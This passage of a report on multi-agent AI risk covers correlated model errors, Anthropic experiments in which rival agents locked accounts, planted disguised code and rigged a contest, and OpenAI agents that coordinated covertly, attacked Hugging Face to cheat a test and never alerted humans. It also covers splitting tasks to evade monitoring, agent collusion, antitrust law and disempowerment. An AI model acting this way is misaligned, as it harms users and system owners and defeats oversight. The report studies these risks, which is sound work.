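Buying models from different companies may do less to prevent shared failures than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has publicly described a link between them. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so using several models as backups for each other may protect less as models improve.

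Agents can also fail together because they influence each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this conformity bias and distinguishes it from monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs without contact. Keeping agents apart can prevent conformity bias, but not failures caused by weaknesses their models share.

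### Agents that make the same choices

Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time and asked them to build a game. Eighteen of them each created a branch, a separate line of work in a shared code store, and named it "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents in this group could talk to each other, those working on similar projects ran into similar failures.

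Thinking alike helps agents when they need to make the same choice, as drivers do when choosing a side of the road, but hurts when they need to make different ones, such as which name to pick or when to send a request. Identical agents with identical information have no basis for deciding which of them should give way unless they use something like a random draw or a numbered list.

The overloaded job queue shows how much harm this can do. Agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted only about one job for every 20,000 requests. Similarity only partly explains this, because each agent also had a selfish reason to send more requests. But a more varied group might have included some agents that backed off. Anthropic's agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma all defected at the same time, so none earned the temporary gain that a lone defector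 gets.

These are examples rather than measurements. Anthropic does not report how groups of people behaved in the same situations, and it started many of the agents with nearly identical contexts. Copies can also come to behave differently over time. The 45 agents that searched for security flaws had the same prompt, but over a long run they built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw.

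A shared context can mislead a group even when its members hold different facts. In Anthropic's job-candidate test, run 400 times per model, groups of agents did worse than a coin flip on most models because the facts they shared pointed to the wrong option. Agents that held a decisive fact either never mentioned it or stopped pressing it once the others agreed, as people often do. Adding members who knew only the shared facts would have made the wrong majority larger.

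### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can avoid conflicts by working on separate files. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. In groups of 80, agents on the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

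The experiment in which three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program in different languages ruled out this solution. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use. It ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

The fighting occurred with every model Anthropic tested. The agents locked each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and planted malicious code disguised as a rival's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version so the rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

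Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by outcome. In some, one agent won by force, usually by revoking the others' access. In others, all but one agent gave up. In the third group, all three agents agreed to a truce that set out how to end the conflict. The remaining runs never settled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of the runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

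The 98% describes only how the conflicts ended. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out and only later restored their access. Anthropic concludes that greater capability does not bring greater restraint, because a more capable agent can also use force sooner. The groups contained only copies of one model. A truce needs everyone's consent, so a single agent from another developer could prevent one by refusing.

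The three instructions were incompatible, so a truce required at least two agents to stop following theirs. Many groups handled this well by apologising in notes or in the messages attached to their code changes, removing their malicious code, explaining the conflicting instructions and asking a human to decide.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest over which version of the program performed best. In one of these, the agent writing in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it called the contest "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to appear to be shopping for a metric. Rust won, and the other two agents handed over the program.

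The contest ended the fighting, but it settled a question that the users who gave the instructions should have decided. The losing agents gave up their users' goals without consulting those users, under a rule that a rival had chosen for its own benefit. Anthropic counts any settlement that all the agents accept as a truce, so a high truce rate does not show that the settlements were fair or that users got what they wanted.

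### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had compatible goals and worked together on a much larger scale. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts.

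In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from each other. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible by the permitted method. On July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks asked for help on a software server that other agents could read. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

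The agents quickly divided up the work. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Agents posted "hold" to make others wait, claimed ownership of shared resources and asked for vetoes before risky steps. Two of them separately invented personal mailboxes within about five hours. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. But the system often worked badly. One agent allowed only 40 seconds for objections, and others overwrote their peers' work or ignored requests to pause.

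Much of this effort rested on a shared mistake. The agents had found a way to work out the answers within hours, but after reading the test's published description, they believed a grader would check how they got the answers. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about the grader they expected. Messages on the board spread the mistaken belief to agents that had not reached it themselves.

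### Did the agents imitate each other?

One agent justified continuing the attack with the words "task impossible, peers doing it", and the pattern of participation also suggests imitation. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it, and the share rose from about 20% soon after one agent reported a breakthrough. But a breakthrough also makes an attack more useful to everyone, so agents might have joined at the same time without copying each other.

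METR used AI agents to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by their reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
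| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Nearly all the agents expected to learn something that could help with their own task, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. Peers still influenced them indirectly, because both the false belief about the grader and the idea that Hugging Face might have the answer came from the board.

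Some agents put the group first. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own attempts, and others pressed them to keep their promises. METR saw little sign of free-riding. But the volunteers often thought they had little to lose. Many believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer, and one decided to sacrifice its run because its chances were "maybe already near zero". Another cancelled its experiment minutes before submitting its work, because the risk to its own score outweighed the benefit to the others.

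Peers could also lead an agent to set aside its doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Occasionally, peers restrained an agent instead. When one agent asked whether to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied.

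A few agents refused to take part, but METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. In its full set of transcripts, it found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it had the authority to deal with them.

### Proposed causes

OpenAI names four patterns behind the incident: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. The evidence for persistence is fairly direct, since 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI believes the communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. Unauthorised messages became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, which fits this explanation but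 does not rule out others. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

A second incident suggests that the problem goes beyond one developer. Anderson reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs at the UK AI Security Institute. He suspects that Anthropic, like OpenAI, trains agents to work under another agent's direction, so we cannot tell from this case whether such training is the cause. If agents learn to communicate simply because it helps them finish hard tasks, removing that training would not be enough to prevent coordination.

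METR's investigation also risked correlated failure, because the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to read transcripts that were far too long for three people to read. The model sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR did not notice the model lying but could not rule it out.

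### Do safe agents make a safe group?

Reid and colleagues warn in their 2025 report that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". One counterexample is enough to prove this. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot send messages outside the company, and a second can send such messages but cannot read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can if the first passes the records to the second. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the general result using three capabilities and a rule that any agents that together hold the first two can reach the third, which is forbidden.

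*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs another counterexample from agents that can send each other numbers. Each agent is safe on every input when it works alone, but a matching pair makes a dangerous request. These proofs rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show how often real groups of safe agents become dangerous.

The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence than it appears, because the agents were not safe to begin with. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. METR's transcripts came only from agents that had used the board, about 1,200 out of tens of thousands, so they cannot show how a typical agent would have reacted to it. OpenAI had also left out the protections it gives its public products. In later tests, restoring the normal instructions and surrounding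 software reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. Making individual agents safer can therefore prevent much of the harm, even if it cannot guarantee a safe group.

The incident does show that a group can make unsafe agents more dangerous. Agents used each other's discoveries, and METR believes that they reached some milestones that no single agent would have. A single agent could not have done some of the experiments, because an agent had to end its own run so that others could see the result. METR cautions that coordinating may also have distracted the agents, and nobody has run the same agents on the same tasks without a message board for comparison.

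The conflicting-instructions experiment is a clearer case. An agent alone on a machine has no rival to sabotage, so an ordinary test of its programming would not reveal the problem, but a test with a simulated rival might. Whether an agent is judged safe on its own therefore depends on which situations its developers test. Anderson accepts that tests of single agents could in theory produce the same behaviour, but argues that they cannot predict how a large group will develop.

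People can also exploit the gap deliberately. Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude to split a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then had other Claude agents carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the campaign from its parts. In the pricing experiments, each seller followed its owner's instruction to maximise profit, and the result harmed buyers. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) cites similar market experiments to support its claim that individually aligned agents can take part in harmful collective behaviour.

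These cases support testing agents together, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends even if each has passed its own safety evaluation. It also advises designing controls for failures that are correlated or build on one another. According to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), existing methods of training, filtering and monitoring agents do not certify that a combined system will behave as required.

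Anderson goes further and argues that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. Agents with ambitious goals get stuck more often and have more reason to recruit help, and the groups that survive attempts to remove them will be the most persistent. The incident gives this argument mixed support. The agents sought help after getting stuck and rebuilt their message board after OpenAI unknowingly erased an earlier one. Some also drifted from their own tasks towards gaining access and credentials for the group. But the group's main aim through July 13 was still to pass a test.

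## Which rules and institutions stop agents from colluding?

If testing agents together reveals that they collude, the operator of the market can forbid collusion in the agents' instructions, penalise it or change how the market works. Legislators and courts can act against the firms that use the agents. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written prohibition with enforced penalties in the same simulated market.

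### Dividing a market between two firms

In this market, two firms each make two goods, A and B, and can produce up to 100 units in total per round. They choose quantities instead of prices (Cournot competition), and the price of each good falls as total output rises. The agents running the firms see past quantities, prices and profits but cannot message each other.

The design comes from an experiment by Lin and others (2024), in which the price of each good was $100 minus half the total quantity. Suppose one firm can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs.

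| | Output of own cheaper good | Output of own dearer good | Price of each good | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 46.7 | 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| They divide the market | 60 | 0 | $70 | $1,800 |

When the firms divide the market, each makes only the good it can make more cheaply and leaves the other to its rival. Buyers pay more, and each firm earns $356 more per round, than if the firms competed.

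Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how far each firm specialised in one good and how far one firm dominated each good, compared with the competitive outcome. They combined these measures into a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). A completely divided market scores 4.

They ran the market under three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rule against collusion. In the second, their prompts contained a notice prohibiting them from coordinating output, dividing the market or restricting production to raise prices. The notice warned that they might be monitored but set no penalty.

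In the third condition, the researchers enforced a "governance graph", a public list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can move to a warning, a fine and finally suspension, with routes back to active. Each round worked as follows:

1. A simple detection program checked the firms' past output for four signs: changes in step with each other, nearly identical output for many rounds, dominance of a good by one firm, and specialisation.
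2. If it found enough evidence, the published rules determined which move to request.
3. A second program checked that the graph allowed the move, carried it out and recorded it in a permanent log.
4. Both firms received a notice of their own status, their rival's status and what they could do to recover.

Fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could not produce anything for a fixed period. A firm that improved its behaviour for two rounds earned a credit it could use to reduce its penalty.

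### What the penalties changed

Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairs of models. In three pairs, both firms used the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and in the other three, the firms used two different models from this group.

| Market division | No rule | Written rule | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 11% | 11% | 48% |
| Moderate | 18% | 20% | 28% |
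| Strong | 21% | 24% | 19% |
| Severe | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Enforcement lowered the average score for all six pairs. The written rule made little difference on average, but under it the score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, penalties deter collusion if the chance of a penalty multiplied by its expected cost is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. In their example, colluding earns an extra $356, and a 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630. This fine deters collusion if the chance of receiving it is at least 56%. With a 100% fine, a 20% chance is enough.

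The threat of penalties did not make the firms comply from the start. The institution issued at least one warning, fine or other measure in 81 of the 90 runs, and in those runs the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. It imposed 427 fines altogether. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from firms responding to penalties they had already received.

### Why the written rule was unreliable

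The agents faced no penalty for breaking the written rule, and they were instructed to maximise long-run profit and settle on the most profitable plan they could find. Even the notice prohibiting collusion included an instruction to maximise their own firm's profit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that prohibitions alone do not reliably constrain agents under pressure to optimise.

The rule was also hard to apply. A firm has a good reason to concentrate on the product it can make cheaply, even without considering its rival, so an agent could specialise without recognising this as the market division that the notice prohibited. Firms in the enforced condition received much clearer notices, which said that they were under review and should diversify. This clearer feedback may account for some of the improvement that the study attributes to penalties. Testing the same notices without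 fines would separate the two effects.

Written rules work better in some other settings. In Keppo and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini sellers cut their prices almost to cost when told to avoid collusion. In Zeng and Rudzicz's, an ethical warning led most larger models to refuse secret tools. An operator would have to test a prompt with each model and market rather than assume it will fail.

### What the collusion score can miss

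The institution penalised concentration and specialisation, which the collusion score also measures. The score could therefore improve without buyers benefiting. Suppose each firm in the example makes 30 units of both goods. The price is still $70, as it is when they divide the market, and each firm earns $1,500, more than it would by competing. But the score is 0 because neither firm specialises or dominates. The detection program might still flag their identical output.

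The score can also overstate collusion. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, firms in the earlier experiment often settled on about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. If each firm does this with a different good, the price is $57.50, which is below the competitive price, but the firms are specialised enough to receive a score of 4.

Profits were lower under enforcement, partly because the firms paid fines. The study's main results do not show how much buyers paid, so they are better evidence that penalties can change agents' behavior than that penalties protect buyers. The researchers chose the fines and thresholds through trial runs in the same market, then fixed them for the final test. They warn that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds.

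### Sanctions on agents that can start again

Authorities have fought human cartels for much longer than colluding AI agents. Idowu and colleagues sort the anti-cartel methods into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance, and ask how each could apply to AI agents. Their analysis is mostly conceptual, but experiments have tested parts of it.

Sanctions against people and companies that collude can be severe. The European Commission fined truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for a long-running cartel, and an Australian court banned two chief executives from managing companies for five years over a waste-processing cartel. An operator can similarly lower an AI agent's reward, take away its tools or exclude it from a market.

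Chica and others (2024) tested penalties on Q-learning agents that set prices for competing platforms. They added a penalty to the learning formula whenever an agent charged more than the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion fell towards zero. However, a regulator would need access to each firm's training to use this method. Language-model agents usually have to read about a penalty or infer it from their results. In Cahyono's verification game, an unexplained penalty had little effect.

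Agents can also escape a record tied to their identity. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer that changes 1% of a banned model's parameters and releases it under a new name. Suppose a ban would cost the agent's owner $10,000 in lost business. If registering an altered copy costs $100, the owner can limit the loss to $100. Sanctions are harder to escape this way if they fall on the firm that owns the agent, such as fines or a forfeited deposit. The fines in *Institutional AI* came out of a firm's profit, so replacing the model would not have recovered the money.

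### Rewarding the first to confess

Leniency programmes are meant to break up cartels by offering immunity or a reduced fine to the first member to confess. Each member knows that another could confess, so each has a reason to do so first. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the truck cartel.

Banerjee (2023) proposes a version for pricing algorithms that rewards a price cut instead of a confession. If one seller cuts its price and the others retaliate with cuts of their own, the market operator tops up the first seller's revenue. In the earlier linear market, if the operator guaranteed that seller the collusive profit of 20.25 in every round of retaliation, undercutting would be more profitable than colluding, no matter how patient the seller was. Each seller would then expect the other to cut its price, so prices would fall to the competitive level and, in theory, the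 operator would never have to pay.

The proposal does not require an agent to understand that it is colluding, which matters because a learning algorithm may have no concept of collusion to report. But sellers could stage price cuts and retaliation to collect the money. Resetting an agent also erases its memory of anything it might confess, unless its operator has kept logs.

Agents may not report wrongdoing even when they can. None of the agents METR studied in the Hugging Face incident alerted a human. Idowu and colleagues suggest paying dedicated agents to report others, although this would give those agents a reason to make false accusations.

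### Monitoring agents that can be copied

Agents may be easier to monitor than people because software can record every message, action and change to memory. Competition authorities already use statistical screens to look for suspicious bids in electricity markets and public procurement. Idowu and colleagues propose logging agents' interactions by default and auditing some of those interactions at random, so that agents cannot predict when someone will check.

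Copying also helps investigators, who could restore an agent and its market to an earlier moment and test how the agent responds to a forced price cut. They could not do this with human managers. Outside a laboratory, though, investigators would need the exact version of the model and its full history.

Even complete records may not show whether agents colluded. Agents with similar training can make the same choice without coordinating, and agents penalised for suspicious patterns may learn to avoid them while still colluding. PROVE relied on a simple check of whether evidence had arrived, but there is no equally simple check for whether a price is high because of collusion.

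### Changing the market or the agents

Market design works equally well on an original agent, a copy and a replacement, because it does not depend on identifying or punishing a particular agent. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, bidders cannot see and punish an undercut before the sale is over.

Hiding prices can also weaken the threat of retaliation. Keppo and colleagues found that patient sellers charged less when one of them could not see the other's prices. They also found less collusion when sellers were more varied, although Lee found no such effect overall. Sealed bids are not enough to prevent collusion if agents can talk elsewhere, as the sellers in *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* did, or if they can read each other's prices on a public board, as Anthropic's sellers did. Hiding prices from sellers may also make it harder for buyers to compare prices.

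Another option is to bring in new competitors. Idowu and colleagues describe how three French mobile operators avoided offering low-cost plans until a fourth company, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. The three then launched cheaper brands. A new AI seller could disrupt collusion in the same way, but it could also learn to charge the high price. Cahyono's replacement agents, similarly, usually learned to collude while the reward continued.

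This result also weakens the case for rotating agents, which Idowu and colleagues include under governance. Organisations rotate human inspectors to keep them from becoming too close to the firms they oversee. Rotating agents can erase what they have learned, but it leaves the incentive to collude unchanged. Other governance measures do not rely on forgetting. A firm can make one team responsible for raising profits and another for setting the thresholds for detecting collusion. It can also introduce agents gradually and give people the power to suspend them. Some public buyers require bidders to certify that they did not consult competitors, and a firm could sign such a declaration for its agents, with legal consequences if it were false.

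Someone must have the authority to impose these measures. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems governed by one organisation, shared environments where several organisations have agreed on rules, and open environments with no central authority. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, the institution could see every firm's quantity and fine any of them. A marketplace might have that power over its sellers, but one that earns a commission on sales might have little reason to push prices down. Where sellers do not share a platform, much of the task falls to competition law.

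### What competition law reaches

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so tacit collusion is normally lawful. It is therefore easier to apply the law to agents that agree on minimum prices in messages than to agents that only react to each other's prices.

The best-known American case on pricing software, against RealPage, involves a different kind of agreement. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), competing landlords supplied confidential data on applications, leases, renewals and occupancy, which the software used to recommend rents to their rivals. The department alleged that RealPage and six landlords had illegally agreed to share this information, and that RealPage and its customers had agreed to use software designed to align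 their prices. It also accused RealPage of monopolising, or trying to monopolise, the market for such software.

Besides the shared data, the department pointed to "guardrails" that overrode the model's normal calculations in ways that tended to push rents up, and to meetings organised around the software where landlords discussed pricing strategies. The case thus rested on contracts, shared data and human conduct, which are absent when separate agents respond only to public prices.

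In November 2025, RealPage and the US Justice Department agreed on a settlement. Its main restrictions concern how RealPage's software gets its information and how freely landlords can ignore the software's recommendations.

| Part of the software or business | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | With narrow exceptions, no confidential data from competing properties |
| Training the models | Confidential data must be at least 12 months old and not come from active leases |
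| Local patterns | Three existing models may not use a geographic variable narrower than a state |
| Accepting recommendations automatically | Each landlord must choose its own settings |
| Limits on price changes | Must apply equally to increases and decreases |
| Meetings with landlords | No discussion of pricing strategies or of trends based on confidential data |

A federal judge approved RealPage's settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage consented without a trial and without admitting the allegations (U.S. Department of Justice, *Proposed Final Judgment*, 2025). It pays no financial penalty (Real Estate News, *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*, 2025). A monitor will check its compliance for three years, with a possible extension.

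Other cases against RealPage continue. RealPage argued that the federal settlement had left the states with nothing to sue over, which the states disputed (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). The court then refused to dismiss the states' case (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2026). In a separate case in the District of Columbia, a judge cancelled the March 2027 trial date (Monterose, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*, 2026).

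On October 15, 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved $359.9 million in settlements between renters and 41 landlords and property managers, who denied wrongdoing. The dismissal covers only the defendants that settled, and IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that claims against RealPage and the remaining defendants continue, although Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, describes the case as settled. The formula for dividing the money uses estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. These estimates suggest how large the harm might have been, but the court did not rule on the allegations.

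The outcome so far shows that American law can restrict a pricing program shared by competitors, especially one that uses their confidential data. It does not establish that independent agents break the law when they collude through public prices. The conduct alleged against RealPage is closer to Tian's experiment, in which one model studied both sellers' records and wrote their shared instructions, than to Fish and colleagues' experiment, in which the sellers were independent.

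### New rules in California and New York

California and New York have passed laws aimed at shared pricing algorithms. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It covers any method used by two or more parties that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other commercial terms. The law prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting its recommendations.

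The statute also makes it easier to begin a case. A plaintiff must make an agreement plausible but need not present facts that tend to rule out independent action. This matters because parallel prices often fit both explanations, and plaintiffs may need a firm's internal records to tell which is right. To win, plaintiffs must still prove an agreement or coercion, so two sellers with separate agents would not break the law just by reacting to each other's prices.

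New York's law, in force since December 2025, targets software that collects and processes information from several landlords and recommends residential rents or lease terms. Landlords can be liable if they knowingly or recklessly set rents based on such recommendations. The law applies even if the information is not confidential, so it goes further than the federal RealPage settlement. RealPage challenged the law as a restriction on free speech, and a federal court temporarily blocked the state's attorney general from enforcing part of it. *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* (Monterose, 2026) reports that RealPage was urging the court in late October 2026 to uphold that ruling.

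### The European Union's approach

European Union law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Firms can break this rule by knowingly replacing competition with practical cooperation, even without a formal agreement. They may still adapt independently to what their competitors do, so purely parallel behaviour is lawful under EU law too.

In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian booking system that limited the discounts travel agencies could offer. The system's administrator had announced the limit in an electronic message. The court held that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice, unless they publicly distanced themselves from it, reported it or rebutted the presumption with other evidence. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew about it. Under this approach, a firm may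 be liable for going along with a shared system it did not design.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm cannot avoid liability for illegal pricing by blaming its algorithm. The guidelines treat the algorithm as under the firm's control, like an employee or consultant. This makes the firm responsible for any violation, but does not make every high price set by an algorithm illegal.

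The Commission has also acted against public signals. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which container shipping companies announced non-binding future price increases. The Commission did not fine the companies, but had them stop publishing such intentions. A comparable remedy for AI sellers might restrict announcements to prices at which customers could buy.

### Who is liable if nobody intended collusion?

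Suppose two shops buy different pricing agents and tell them only to maximise profit. The agents never exchange messages or confidential data, yet each learns to punish the other's price cuts. An agreement between the shops is hard to identify. The economist Joseph Harrington argued in 2018 that American law did not cover such autonomous collusion, and proposed banning the pricing algorithms that produce it.

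The first argument for changing the law is that buyers can pay as much when agents collude as they would under a deliberate cartel. Firms may also be able to get the benefits of a cartel without leaving the evidence that courts look for. Requiring human intent would protect a firm that chose its software carefully and asked few questions about how it worked.

Critics also consider the RealPage settlement too narrow. Hepner, a lawyer with the American Economic Liberties Project, says in a Common Dreams article, "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing." The line between public and confidential data can also favor software companies. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) specified in a proposed judgment for the landlord Willow Bridge that information is not non-public or competitively sensitive merely because it is sold by subscription.

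However, a broader rule could penalise ordinary competition. Sellers need to follow their rivals' prices to compete with them, and rising costs can lead them all to raise prices at once. A high price may also result from a badly designed agent rather than a threat of retaliation. If the law prohibited high prices or parallel price changes by themselves, firms would struggle to know how to comply. Idowu and colleagues also warn that sanctions could discourage useful cooperation between agents and unfairly punish firms for behaviour they did not program.

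The two positions partly concern different cases. When competitors knowingly share a pricing tool, existing law already offers a way to establish responsibility, and the new state laws extend it. The legal gap is larger for independent agents, but evidence that they raise real prices is limited. Even the study of German petrol stations relied on inferences about which stations used algorithms. The size of the harm that a ban on parallel pricing would address is therefore unknown, while the ban would certainly have drawbacks.

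A narrower rule could be based on how an algorithm responds to its rivals. Investigators could force a price cut and check whether the agent punishes undercutting. This test would catch the Q-learning agents in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. It would miss sellers that keep prices high without threats, and its results might depend on the rival and the starting conditions. Investigators would also have to distinguish punishment from a normal competitive response.

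Such a test could at least warn a firm about its agent. A firm that kept using an agent after learning that it punished price cuts could not plausibly claim that the outcome was unforeseen. But a rule based only on what firms knew would reward them for not testing, so it would have to come with a duty to test. Regulators could start with large sellers and software suppliers, for which testing would cost less relative to the possible harm.

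They would still have to decide who bears the cost when an agent fails. The candidates Idowu and colleagues list are the company that developed the model, the firm that adapted and deployed it, and the platform that arranged the interactions. The agent cannot be held liable because it has no legal personality. The deploying firm is the most natural starting point, since it receives the extra profit and can stop using the agent. But a supplier serving several competitors may know more than any of them about the combined effect of their agents, and holding only its customers liable would give it little reason to look for collusion.

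## How do people and institutions come to depend on AI systems?

A firm that is liable for its AI agents can stop using them, but this may be costly if it can no longer do the work itself. That cost also weakens the firm's position when it bargains with the agents' supplier. The sociologist Richard Emerson described this link between dependence and power long before AI agents existed.

### Power as the other side's dependence

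Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship rather than to a person or group. A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants something that B controls, and falls as A's other ways of getting it improve. Power is the amount of resistance that one party could overcome in the other. Emerson's theory rests on two equations:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

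power of B over A = dependence of A on B

A supplier has power over those who depend on it, even if it never makes a demand. When two parties depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but each can still influence the other.

In an invented example, a city office has 50 caseworkers who each decide 20 benefit claims a day, or 1,000 in total. The office hands this work to a supplier's AI agents, and the supplier later withdraws them. The table shows the backlog that would build up before another supplier's agents were running. Each row adds a change to the one above.

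| Change at the office | New claims a day | Claims staff can decide | Days to replace the agents | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 caseworkers stay | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 0 |
| 40 caseworkers leave | 1,000 | 200 | 30 | 24,000 |
| The other 10 get out of practice | 1,000 | 120 | 30 | 26,400 |
| Records and software come to fit only this supplier | 1,000 | 120 | 90 | 79,200 |
| The office takes on more claims because the agents are fast | 3,000 | 120 | 90 | 259,200 |

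The switching costs and the extra work each roughly triple the backlog. If every late claim costs the office $10, losing the agents would cost it about $2.6 million, so the office would be better off accepting any supplier demand that costs less. If losing the contract would cost the supplier only $300,000, the supplier has what Emerson calls a power advantage, here worth about $2.3 million. Emerson left the choice of units to whoever applies the theory.

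Emerson thought that unequal relationships tend to be unstable, because the stronger party uses its power and the weaker one looks for a way out. The office could make the relationship more equal by taking on fewer claims or keeping a second supplier ready. It could also make itself more valuable to the supplier, for example as a prominent reference customer, or join with other offices so that the supplier cannot easily replace them all.

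A weaker party can also change its values so that giving in hurts less, which Emerson calls cost reduction. The office might decide that whatever the agents produce is a good decision. This would make the arrangement more comfortable and durable, but leave the office just as dependent.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Changing suppliers would end the office's dependence on one company, but not on AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if a whole society came to rely on AI in this way. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems need human labour and thought. People also steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, but much of that influence depends on people being needed. In Emerson's terms, people have power over institutions because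 institutions depend on them.

Competition gives firms a reason to replace people with AI even if the firms see the risk. A company that has people check every decision may lose to one that lets its agents act without waiting for approval. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, so those skills may decline before AI can replace them.

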